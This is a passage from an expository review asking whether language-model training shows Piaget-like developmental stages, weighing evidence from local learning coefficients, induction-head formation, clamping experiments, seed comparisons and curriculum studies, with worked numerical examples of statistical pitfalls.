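Randomly shifting the curves avoids the need for such a simple formula. A researcher moves each behaviour's curve earlier or later by a random amount, without changing its shape, and measures how tightly the change points cluster. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the change points cluster at least as tightly as they do in the real curves. The shifts should stay within the part of training where such changes plausibly happen, and it may be better to measure them on a logarithmic scale than in training steps.

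With many seeds, a researcher can pair the copying curve from one run with the grammar curve from another, then check whether curves from the same run line up better than these mixed pairs. The mixed pairs keep the usual timing of each skill, so the comparison tests only whether the two skills move together. It would miss a link if every run had the same timing, and it could give a misleading result if some seeds learned everything faster.

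No study seems to have put all of this together for several behaviours. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) takes the first step by applying change-point detection to separate categories of grammar. Hong and Hong describe "synchronized cusps" in several statistics, but these are not independent measurements. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* comes closer. It fixed its thresholds before testing two families of OLMo models it had not yet examined, and the previous-token heads again formed before copying began. This carefully tests whether a mechanism forms before its behaviour, but not whether many behaviours change at once.

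Evanson and colleagues randomly shuffled the order in which each model acquired its skills. Their test shows that the models share an order, but it does not measure how closely the changes cluster. Their data would suit the missing test of clustering well, since they cover 64 learned skills and 48 seeds, with a measurement every 100 steps. The test could be run without training another model.

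## Do layers, heads and components change as one structure?

Piaget held that each stage is organised as a structured whole, whose parts depend on one another and change together. If a network's stages meet this criterion, preventing one part from forming, or supplying it ready-made, should change how the others develop. Such dependence could exist among a few attention heads without extending to the whole network.

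### Measuring one head at a time

The LLC is a single number for the whole network and does not show which parts have changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated it separately for each head of the two-layer language model with stages LM1 to LM5. They kept every weight outside the head fixed and let the random walk change only the weights inside it. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code. The refined LLC is the limit of

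−log₂[ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]

as ε shrinks, where V(ε) is the volume of settings of the head whose loss on the chosen text is within ε of the current loss. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the head's weights each time the tolerance halves.

A head's refined LLC curve can show when the head changed, but not whether it depends on another head. Take the loss (w₁ + w₂)² from earlier, and suppose w₁ belongs to one head and w₂ to another. The pair has an LLC of 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. Each head alone also has a refined LLC of 1/2, because nothing cancels a change in its weight when the other weight is fixed. If the loss is instead w₁² + w₂², the heads don't interact and the pair has an LLC of 1, but each head still has a refined LLC of 1/2.

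The model has 16 heads. By the end of training, two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads and one attended mainly to the current token. The other 11 memorised common sequences of tokens, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams. The curves for all the heads looked similar early in training, then diverged by type. Curves for heads of the same type had peaks and turning points at similar times. A clustering program given only the curves grouped the heads largely by type, but each layer had just eight heads and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye.

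A boundary in the LLC of the whole network is not necessarily a boundary for every head. Some of the researchers' additional runs had no LM3, the stage in which the model's overall LLC falls, but the refined LLCs of the multigram heads always began to fall after LM2. Presumably other heads were becoming more complex fast enough to keep the overall LLC from falling.

Even the two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart, and disabling each in turn confirmed the gap. At the end of training, their refined LLCs were almost equal on ordinary text, but the later head's was clearly higher on code. That head also mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

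Some results point to a shared pattern. When Wang and colleagues measured the LLC of the whole network on stories, scientific abstracts and text in several languages, the curves mostly looked the same shape as the original, but at different heights. Only the curves for code were very different. The broad stages are therefore not limited to one kind of text, but a curve for all the weights can't show how many heads changed.

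### How the induction circuit comes together

The induction circuit started to form long before it worked. Hoogland and colleagues tracked this with a composition score, which they calculated from the weights alone:

score = ‖MW‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W‖)

W describes what a first-layer head writes, M describes how a second-layer head uses what it reads to determine where it attends, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. The score is higher when the second head reads more from the directions the first head writes to.

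The future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2 (step 900), but their attention did not change much until LM4 (step 8,500). *Embryology of a Language Model* describes the rise in composition as gradual from about step 2,000 and steeper from around step 8,500. Later, the induction heads continued to compose with the previous-token heads, while their composition with other first-layer heads declined. So the heads were already connected when LM4 began, and the connection then strengthened faster.

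Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the dependence directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Their two-layer transformer was given two labelled images and had to label a third, as in their later work on competing strategies. Here, however, the labels changed at random between problems, so memorising them didn't help. The network first learned to choose between the two labels in the problem, which made it right half the time. After a plateau, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

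The researchers then repeated the training using a method they call clamping. At every step, they replaced the activity of a chosen part of the circuit with ideal values and let the network learn the rest. To keep the circuit simple, they left only one second-layer head active.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
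| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All the first-layer work | Matching and copying | A drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First-layer work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First-layer work and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| First-layer work and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |

The first-layer subcircuit passes information about each token to the next position. The matching subcircuit finds the earlier image that resembles the new one, and the copying subcircuit sends the earlier image's label to the output. Singh and colleagues concluded that the interaction of these three subcircuits causes the jump.

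They illustrate this with a product of three quantities. In the simplest case, the strengths a, b and c are single numbers, the circuit works when abc = 1, and each strength grows in proportion to the product of the other two:

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

with matching equations for b and c. Suppose every strength that the network has to learn starts at 0.01, and the rest are fixed at 1.

| Strengths to learn | Time until abc reaches 0.1 | Time from 0.1 to 0.9 |
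|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |

Each additional part makes the wait much longer but hardly affects the rise. The comparison with the real network is only rough, because supplying parts there also shortened the drop. But it explains how *Understanding AI from the Inside* can describe induction heads as emerging abruptly even though the subcircuits develop fairly smoothly on their own.

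The subcircuits also responded to different features of the data. Adding image classes slowed matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump. This counts as coherence because the progress of one part affects how fast the others can learn, but the parts don't all develop on the same schedule.

The functions in the circuit depended on one another more than the individual heads did. With all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads at different times. Removing the strongest head from the trained network lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. The heads' contributions were additive, so the remaining heads could make up for a missing one. One head was the second to become an induction head in the full network but was among the slower ones when it trained alone, which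 suggests that the strongest head may have helped it form.

### Work that moves between heads

The language model also reorganised on a larger scale. Until about the end of LM3, the multigram heads in both layers seem to have memorised simple sequences independently. The first-layer heads then began to forget some of these sequences and support the second-layer heads, which took on harder patterns such as nested brackets. At step 8,500, for example, a first-layer head helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, this task had passed to a second-layer head that had no apparent role in it earlier. The two previous-token heads had also memorised simple sequences at first.

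Wang and colleagues used sentences with brackets to test the new dependence. They disabled the first-layer multigram heads only in the input to one second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the time they expected. It had little effect on brackets without nesting by the end of training. The test covers only one second-layer head and artificial sentences, but it shows that a dependence developed during training, which similar curves alone could not show.

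Most of the model's heads took part in this reorganisation, so it comes closer to a structured whole than the induction circuit does. It was also slow, and the second-layer heads' refined LLCs for simple sequences did not start to fall until LM5. The current-token head's composition with the second-layer multigram heads rose sharply near the end of LM4 and fell just as sharply early in LM5. LM5 looked uneventful in the overall measurements despite these internal changes.

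### Layers of the regression model

In the regression model, the final normalisation layer was not the only part that became simpler. Hoogland and colleagues call these changes collapses.

| Part | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | Nearly stopped using one of its five directions | From the second half of LR2 |
| Positional encoding | Used fewer directions | From the second half of LR2, into LR3 |
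| Some attention heads | Settled on fixed positions, whatever the input | From near the end of LR2 |
| Final normalisation layer | Many weights went to zero | From near the end of LR2, mainly in LR3 and LR4 |
| Most earlier normalisation layers | Many weights shrank | From halfway through LR2, most clearly in LR4 |

The researchers report that the collapse of the normalisation weights was strongest near the output and spread to earlier layers in LR4. But the earlier layers had begun to change before the final one. "Spread" therefore describes when their weights became small, not when they began to change, and nothing shows that the collapse at the output caused the others.

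The timing of changes in the attention heads is also mixed. Hoogland and colleagues measured how widely each head spread its attention, and found that changes in this spread lined up closely with the stages. But only some heads narrowed their attention, and the heads kept spreading it widely throughout training when processing the examples' inputs rather than their outputs.

A large change in the LLC of the whole network can also come from a local change. Suppose one layer stops using one direction, and the next layer has 64 outputs. The 64 weights that multiply that direction no longer affect the output, so the LLC falls by 64 × 1/2 = 32. For comparison, the real model's LLC fell by 44 during LR4. This is only an illustration, because the real model's unused directions never quite disappeared and normalisation complicates the calculation.

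### How heads respond to different tokens

*Embryology of a Language Model* takes another approach to the same language model. It measures a susceptibility for each head and each token to be predicted. Roughly, one makes small random changes to the head's weights and calculates

susceptibility = −covariance( rise in overall loss, token's loss − overall loss )

Suppose half the changes have no effect, and the other half raise the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on a repeated name by 0.52. The covariance is 0.0025, so the susceptibility is −0.0025. A negative value suggests the head helps predict the name, while a positive one suggests it favours something else.

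Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers used a program to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together on a flat map. At step 900, the end of LM1, different types of token were mixed together. The susceptibilities changed rapidly in LM2 and LM3, but the map still looked scrambled at the end of LM3. By the end of LM4, tokens that continue a repeated pattern had separated from tokens that end words. The previous-token, current-token and induction heads were most responsible for this separation, and the corresponding heads stood out as a group in all four seeds.

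Another structure, made up of spaces that come after other spaces, developed differently. It had split off from the main body of the map by the end of LM3, then rejoined it at one end by the end of LM4 and at the other during LM5. The network seemed to be learning to count spaces, possibly with many heads, but the researchers don't yet know how.

The maps are weak evidence for the stage boundaries because the researchers chose the four checkpoints to match the ends of stages. Agreement between susceptibilities and refined LLCs is also not independent confirmation, because susceptibilities approximate how a refined LLC responds when a token becomes slightly more common.

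The heads moved together during training, but this does not show that they formed an organised whole. At step 900, a single axis accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the susceptibilities, and all the heads moved in the same direction along it. The axis was strongest when the heads had barely specialised, and its share fell to 95.2% by the end of training, so the heads may have moved together because they were still alike. The axis could also partly reflect that the loss on some tokens is sensitive to almost any change in the weights.

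### Tracking features across checkpoints

Researchers studying larger models often look at features, which are directions in a network's internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable patterns. A sparse dictionary is a long list of these directions, chosen so that a few at a time can reproduce the activity. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint are hard to compare, so researchers use crosscoders, which fit one shared dictionary to several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time*, for example, scores each feature's relative strength at two checkpoints from 0 (specific to one) to 1 (specific to the other).

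Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appear later. One would expect this if much of a network reorganises at once, but the features could also have formed separately in response to the same data.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a shared dictionary to the readout, the matrix that turns the network's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. The researchers combined six measures of change into an index that is high only when several are large at once. To test whether the large changes overlapped by more than chance, they shifted each measure in time at random. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and the overlap was unlikely to be chance (p =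 0.005 in two and 0.04 in the third). The evidence was weaker in OLMo-2-7B (p = 0.12).

The six measures describe the same matrix, so a period of fast learning could raise them all. The features also didn't share one pattern of growth. In the two smaller Pythia models, some peaked early and faded, some persisted and others appeared late. But these categories depend on where the analysis begins. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features faded early in the main analysis, but only 0.02% did when it began at step 256.

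The readout also lagged behind the rest of the network. At step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state of Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, while the model's own choice between the two verbs was no better than chance. A token's score is the product of the internal state h and the token's row w in the readout, so its change has three parts:

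Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Suppose the score is the product of h and w. If h rises from 1 to 2 and w rises from 1 to 3, the score rises from 1 to 6. The change in h alone would add 1, the change in w alone would add 2, and the remaining 2 requires both changes. A jump in the output can therefore come from two components that developed at different times.

He and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. As this rate rose from a quarter of normal to four times normal, the step at which a typical readout feature peaked fell from 128 to 32. The faster readout also caught up with the internal states sooner, but the models' final losses differed by no more than 0.06. Evidently, one component's timing can change a good deal and the network can still reach a similar loss. However, the models had only 31 million parameters, and the researchers trained each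 one only once.

### How far the dependence extends

Coherence is well supported within the induction circuit, where the rest of the circuit learned faster when researchers supplied one part. The multigram heads show that it can extend over much of a small network. There is little evidence that the whole network behaves this way at each stage, and some evidence against it. The one-layer model learned the two-token frequencies just as early as the two-layer model, so that part of development did not depend on the second layer. During LM4, the multigram heads in the two layers composed more with each other and less with the induction heads. The multigram and induction heads seem to have become more separate as they matured, though they still shared parts such as the current-token head.

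Clamping could test this more directly. Researchers could supply a working induction circuit from the start of language training and see whether the bracket-matching heads and the structure for counting spaces still form at their usual times. If the network is one structured whole, their development should change substantially. A small shift would be hard to interpret, because all the heads learn from the same loss, and a model that already handles repetition has different errors left to correct. As a control, researchers could supply another mechanism that lowers the loss by about as much, such as the memorised multigrams. If both interventions shift the other structures equally, the effect probably comes from the shared loss rather than a specific dependence on the induction circuit.

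## Do stages come in the same order in every run?

Piaget called a constant order of succession the minimum requirement for stages. Brainerd pointed out that this requirement has to apply to behaviours, since a first stage comes before a second one by definition. Likewise, if researchers number the periods of each training run in the order they find them, LM1 will precede LM2 in every run. To test whether the order is constant, researchers need to identify each period by the network's behaviour or internal structure, then check whether the periods stay in the same order when the seed, network design, data or data order changes.

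### Different seeds

Hoogland and colleagues trained each of their two transformers with five seeds. They found stages LM1 to LM4 in every run of the language model, but in three runs LM5 split into further stages. LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so the extra boundaries may mean little. They found LR1 to LR5 in every run of the regression model, with very little variation.

This comparison uses the loss and LLC curves, so it shows that the same rises and falls recur. Numbering the stages in order does not guarantee this, because LM3 is a fall between two rises and could have been missing. But five runs cannot rule out exceptions. If 45% of all runs had a different pattern, five runs would still all match about 5% of the time. In fact, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had additional runs of the language model with no LM3.

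In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new random seeds each. Together with the original runs, this gave 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. They then used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which explains a series of measurements as the output of a few discrete hidden states. The measurements were statistics of the parameters, such as their overall size, and the HMM had five states, numbered 0 to 4. In 48 of the 50 runs, the network went through the states in sequence and never returned to an earlier one.

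| Parameters | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Step 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

These are averages over seeds. For the largest model, they leave out the two exceptional runs, but the timing of the first transition still varied by about 22,600 steps either way. An invariant order allows such differences.

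The two exceptional runs entered state 2 early and jumped from there to state 4, never reaching state 3. At least one also fell back to state 0. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped sharply. A supporter of stages could exclude these as failed runs, as a psychologist might exclude a child with a serious illness. This is reasonable only if failure can be recognised without looking at the order of the states. That was possible here, because the same two runs also stood out in their final accuracy and loss.

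The order of the phases can be the same in two runs even when the networks learn different things. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of Pythia models trained with five of these seeds. For two models that give probabilities p and q to each possible next token, they measured

divergence = sum over tokens of p · log(p / q)

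and averaged it over many pieces of text and pairs of seeds. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

They found four phases. Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. From step 16 to 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each token is. From step 256 to 2,000, they began to use context and quickly grew apart. After that they slowly became more alike again, although the smallest models ended up about as different as they had been at the start.

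Models can grow apart while their loss falls, as it did throughout this period. For example, suppose only two of four possible words ever come next, each half the time. Two models that give all four words equal probability each have a loss of 1.39, and the divergence between them is 0. Later, one model gives the two correct words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the other gives them 0.2 and 0.6, and both give 0.1 to each of the other words. Each model's loss has fallen to 1.06, but their divergence has risen to 0.44.

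By the end of training, the models largely agreed on common tokens, but on rare ones they agreed less than before training began. Van der Wal and colleagues found something similar on multiple-choice questions, where agreement between models trained from different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled near 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspect the early peak came from all the models choosing the same wrong answers.

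All these runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, so comparing runs with different seeds cannot show how much of the shared timing comes from the schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues report that the models' internal representations changed at a rate that roughly followed the schedule, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the warm-up period may have distorted their results.

### Different designs, sizes and datasets

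*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 checkpoints from a much wider range of models. These included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models trained on a different dataset, and 18 small models trained for the study. Six of the 18 were transformers, six used a design called Mamba and six used one called RWKV. Mamba and RWKV process text by updating a running summary of what came before, and have no attention heads like a transformer's.

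An n-gram is a series of n words. The researchers calculated how likely each word was to follow the previous n − 1 words in the training data, for n from 1 to 5. They then measured how closely the model's predictions matched these probabilities at every checkpoint. In every model, the predictions matched single-word frequencies best at first, then pairs, then longer and longer sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones weakened, most of all in larger models.

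The three designs went through the phases in the same order, and when they trained on the same text, their predictions for individual words had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every step from 80 onward. Timing varied more between the other models. Larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through them later.

The measurements overlap somewhat because the method calculates some "5-gram" probabilities from shorter sequences when the five-word sequence is missing from the training data. But this overlap does not force the stages into a particular order. A model that went straight from guessing to using four words of context would match all the n-gram probabilities best at about the same time, and none of the models did that.

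Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system that learns to predict the next word may inevitably go through these phases. The order is at least likely, because the network gets far more examples of each short pattern than of each longer one. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a million words of text contain on average about 1,000 examples of what follows each word, but only about one example of what follows each pair of words.

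"Inevitably" is still too strong. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens. More importantly, all the models learned from natural English text, where some words are much more common than others. Edelman and colleagues' transformer skipped its long plateau when symbol frequencies were useless for prediction, so a network does not have to spend a long time on frequencies before learning to use context.

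Evidence also suggests that models learn more specific skills in a similar order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) was an early report that language models learn English grammar in a consistent order. Liu and colleagues later ranked their 91 tasks separately for each of nine models, by when the model first passed a fixed level of accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64, even though the models came from four families with different training data.

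The method may overstate this agreement in two ways. First, the researchers ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. Two models that failed to learn the same 30 tasks would have a correlation of about 0.69 even if they learned the other 61 in unrelated orders.

Second, the agreement did not hold when Liu and colleagues used a relative threshold, a fraction of each model's best score on the task. For example, a model might improve on two tasks at the same relative pace, from zero to 100% accuracy on one and from zero to 55% on the other. It would pass 50% accuracy on the first task after half of its improvement, but on the second only after 91%. A fixed threshold would put the easier task first, although the model learned both at the same time. The shared order may therefore mostly reflect how difficult the tasks are. Evanson and colleagues did find a shared order with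 a relative threshold, but all their models had the same design.

### The same text in a different order

Piaget expected children to go through the stages in the same order even when their experiences differed. The closest equivalent test for a network is to change the order of its training text. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) did this with Pythia models in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*. One set of runs used a random order. The others sorted the same text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by how common its words are, or by how varied its verbs are, always from low scores to high.

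Elgaar and Amiri fitted a hidden Markov model with five states to training runs of the 14-million-parameter model. The network went through the same sequence of phases under all four orderings of the training data, which differed mainly in how long it spent in each phase. For example, sorting the data by word frequency lengthened one of the middle phases, while the other two ways of sorting lengthened the next one. The researchers conclude that sorting the data does not create new stages.

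Elgaar and Amiri fitted a single HMM to all four orders together, which favours this conclusion. An HMM has one set of states and one table of probabilities for moving between them, so the joint fit could not have produced a separate map for each order. Yet they argue that each order would have had its own map if the orders had led to different kinds of development. The fit could still have shown a difference if, for instance, one order had skipped a state or been the only one to enter a particular state.

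Even separate maps might agree when training has no stages. Suppose the average size of the weights rises steadily from 0 to 10 in every run, at a speed that depends on the data. If the five states cover 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on, every run will pass through all five in the same order and only the time in each will differ. Elgaar and Amiri found this pattern. A steady rise like this could explain it, and could also explain the orderly runs in *PolyPythias*. A stricter test would fit the HMM only to the random-order runs and check how well it describes the sorted ones.

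Elgaar and Amiri also trained the 31-million-parameter model once with one of the sorted orders reversed. This lowered accuracy through most of training, so the direction mattered. But they left this run out of the HMM analysis, although reversing the order is the most obvious way to disturb a fixed sequence of stages.

The orders also affected particular skills. Averaged over five model sizes, sorting by verb variety raised final accuracy on one type of grammar question by about 9 percentage points compared with random order. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. These differences may not come from difficulty alone, since sorting by word frequency also puts much of the computer code early and much of the web text late. Whatever the cause, networks can go through the same sequence of parameter statistics and still differ considerably in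 what they can do.

### When the data reverse the order

The two-layer language model memorised common sequences before it acquired in-context learning. In some labelling tasks, networks develop these abilities in the opposite order. Singh and colleagues' network, for example, first copied labels from its input and later relied on remembering them. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) had already reported this slow shift in unusually long training runs, where the training loss kept falling. The shift happened even when the examples in the input were enough to solve every training problem.

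Earlier researchers stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, so the ability looked permanent. An order of stages based on a short run may therefore be missing the last stage.

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced the appearance and disappearance of in-context learning to properties of the training data. They analysed a simple model with one predictor that uses the context, another that uses the weights, and a gate that selects between them. A full transformer trained on similar data behaved much the same way.

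A simplified example shows how such a model could reverse the order. Suppose that the network needs 50,000 examples to learn the context predictor, which is then wrong 10% of the time, and that the memory predictor's error on a class is 1/n after the network has seen that class n times. Memory is then at least as accurate as context once the network has seen the class ten times. If the class makes up 1% of the data, this takes about 1,000 examples, so the network will memorise the label long before it can use the context. If the class appears once in 100,000 examples, it takes about a million, so the network will use the context first and memory later.

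A third result seems to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that simple word statistics come before more abstract patterns. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found that the most abstract patterns came first. They trained 100 tiny transformers on an artificial language in which words from categories M, N, P and Q always follow one another in that order. The 40 words in Q are divided into two groups of 20, and each of these into two groups of 10. The P word determines which group of 10 the Q word comes from.

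The networks first learned that some word from Q comes next, then narrowed it down to the right 20 words and finally to the right 10. A network that simply memorised which words follow which would go straight to the right 10. In one example from early in training, the 40 words to which the model gave the highest probabilities were exactly the 40 words in Q, but the groups were mixed together, so some combinations that never occur in the language ranked above some that do. Some psychologists describe children as taking the reverse path, starting with specific words.

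Frequency may explain this result as well. Every sentence in the artificial language is evidence that Q follows P, but only a quarter of the sentences contain any particular group of 10, so the abstract pattern is more common. The results therefore do not support a general rule that either specific or abstract patterns come first.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott measured each level by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to all the words in the correct group. This measure guarantees part of the order. The correct 10 words are among the correct 20, which are among the 40, so the total for the 10 can never exceed the total for the 20 or the 40. Whatever the threshold, the larger group must reach it first or at the same time.

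A fairer measure would divide each total by the next larger one. If a model gives 0.60 to Q, 0.55 to the correct 20 and 0.50 to the correct 10, both ratios are above 0.9. This model can already distinguish the small groups, even though it often predicts a word from the wrong category, so the ratios could rise before the total for Q does. The mixed ranking is better evidence for the researchers' claim than the totals are, because it could have turned out differently.

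### Orders that could not have been different

Brainerd called this kind of order a measurement sequence, in which each skill consists of the previous one plus something new. His example was addition and multiplication. Multiplying is adding the same number repeatedly, so a child may be able to do neither, only addition, or both. A psychologist who found a child who could multiply but not add would naturally conclude that one of the tests was faulty. The order therefore needs no explanation, although how children learn to multiply still does.

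Brainerd objected that a universal order of this type is not evidence of stages. Everyone learns to multiply before learning to differentiate polynomials, but nobody concludes that these are stages of the mind. He made this objection to many of Piaget's sequences, but not to all of them.

A network could memorise the multiplication table without being able to add, so addition is guaranteed to come first only if the network multiplies by adding. Liu and colleagues' combined tasks raise the same question of whether one skill depends on another. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters. If a model gets each part right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 64% of the time, so the combined task will pass any fixed accuracy threshold later than its parts. Liu and colleagues found that combined tasks usually came after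 their parts, but not always. The exceptions may be noise, or the model may have found a way to do the whole task without being able to do each part on request.

Induction heads are a clearer case. They cannot work without information about previous tokens, so it makes sense that previous-token heads came first in the language model. That information does not have to come from a separate head, though. When Olsson and colleagues built it into the keys, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning. This dependence also does not determine how long the network takes to develop induction heads after previous-token heads.

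A similar dependence appears in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026). In the paper's artificial language, each grammatical structure has its own typical contexts, which cannot be inferred from the individual words. A network must be able to recognise a structure in some form before it can learn where that structure tends to occur.

The stage orders reported so far fall into three groups: some follow from logic or from how the stages are measured, some are likely but avoidable, and some vary.

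| Reported order | Could it have been different? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token information, then working induction heads | No | The heads need this information to find a match |
| Total probability of a large group of words, then of a smaller group inside it | No | The smaller total can never exceed the larger one |
| Separate tasks, then a task that combines them | Rarely | The combined test usually requires both skills |
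| Word frequencies, then longer and longer sequences | Yes, but unlikely in natural text | Short patterns provide many more examples |
| Five HMM states in sequence | Yes, but unlikely if the parameters drift steadily | Two of the 50 runs broke the sequence |
| A fall in the LLC, then the formation of induction heads | Yes | Some runs had no such fall |
| Memorisation, then in-context learning | Yes | Some labelling tasks reverse the order |

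The orders in the first two rows would be the same in every successful run whether or not networks have stages, so finding them again with more seeds doesn't strengthen the case for stages. The n-gram order is more informative because it held across three designs and a wide range of sizes, although it wasn't logically necessary. But it may reflect the properties of text more than those of networks.

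Training a language model first on repeated sequences of random tokens could test whether the order is fixed. The frequencies of individual tokens and pairs would not help the model predict the next token, but an induction head would help a lot. If induction heads formed first and the model learned word frequencies only after switching to ordinary text, the usual order would depend on the data. Singh and colleagues' labelling network already shows that induction heads can form without any knowledge of word sequences. The experiment would support Piaget's stronger claim, that each stage makes the next one possible, only if the model had trouble forming induction heads without first learning the simpler statistics.

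## Do segmentation methods find stages or impose them?

Training runs can go through the same periods in the same order even if the periods are only slices of a smooth curve. To see how well such slices can fit, suppose a measurement rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during training. Divide the run into K equal periods and replace the line in each period with its average, which gives a staircase with K steps. The variance of the whole line is 1/12. Within one period, the line covers only 1/K of its range, so the variance that the staircase misses is 1/(12K²). The staircase therefore explains a share of the variance equal to

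1 − 1/K²

This is 75% for two stages, 89% for three and 96% for five, although a straight line has no stages at all.

So a good fit is not evidence of stages. Better evidence would be a staircase that fits better than a smooth curve, or boundaries that stay in place when researchers change settings unrelated to the network. Van der Maas and Molenaar compared a step with a polynomial curve in their study of children's conservation scores, but researchers who segment training runs rarely make such a comparison.

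### Plateaus in the LLC curve

Hoogland and colleagues place stage boundaries by first fitting a Gaussian process to their LLC estimates, which draws a smooth curve through the noisy points by assuming that values at nearby times are similar. They then calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. They place a boundary wherever this slope is zero. If the curve flattens without turning, the slope may never reach zero, so they also accept points where it is locally closest to zero and within a small tolerance.

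The researchers say the result is sensitive to four choices: the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to measure the slope against steps or their logarithm, and the tolerance. Once someone has fixed these, a program can place the boundaries without further human judgment, but the researchers still used judgment when they set aside the possible extra boundaries within LM5.

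The choice between steps and their logarithm affects only some of the boundaries. For any curve λ(t), the two slopes are related by

dλ/d(log t) = t · dλ/dt

Since t is positive, the two slopes are zero at the same steps. A peak or trough in the LLC therefore stays at the same step whichever time scale researchers use, but a point where the curve only flattens may move.

| Step | Slope per unit of log t | Slope per 1,000 steps |
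|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 25,000 | 6 | 0.24 |

The curve flattens near step 5,000 and then gets steeper when plotted against the logarithm of the training step, so there is a boundary if the tolerance is above 2. When plotted against the step itself, the same curve keeps flattening, with no special point at step 5,000.

The published changes in the LLC show which boundaries are turning points. The LLC must have peaked between two stages if it rose in the first and fell in the second, but it only flattened between them if it rose in both.

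| Boundary | Step | LLC before and after | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1–LM2 | 900 | Rises, rises | Nearly flat |
| LM2–LM3 | 6,500 | Rises, falls | Peak |
| LM3–LM4 | 8,500 | Falls, rises | Trough |
| LM4–LM5 | 17,000 | Rises, rises | Nearly flat |
| LR1–LR2 | 1,000 | Rises, rises | Nearly flat |
| LR2–LR3 | 40,000 | Rises, falls | Peak |
| LR3–LR4 | 126,000 | Falls, falls | Nearly flat |
| LR4–LR5 | 320,000 | Falls, rises | Trough |

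Half of the boundaries depend on the tolerance. If the researchers had accepted only true turning points, each network would have had three stages instead of five.

A nearly flat point can still mark a real change. The boundary at step 900 has some of the best independent support, because the model's predictions were closest to the two-token frequencies at about that time. The boundary between LR1 and LR2 is also clearly visible in the loss. But in both cases, the evidence of a change comes from other measurements. The boundary between LR3 and LR4 has less such evidence, since the main change on both sides is that normalisation weights shrink.

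Peaks and troughs survive a change in how training time is measured, but may not survive noise or heavier smoothing. The LLC fell by only 1.57 in LM3, and on a logarithmic axis this stage is about a seventh as wide as LM2. Enough smoothing would erase the fall and merge LM2, LM3 and LM4 into one long rise. In LR5, the LLC rose by 3.56, but repeated estimates for the regression model had a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training. The researchers used the same random noise at every checkpoint, which should cancel some of the error in comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints. The rise may therefore be real, but re-estimating the whole curve with several noise sequences would be a better test.

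Another source of error is that the LLC requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, and networks in training usually are not. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that their estimates may describe a different landscape, in which the network's current position is a resting point.

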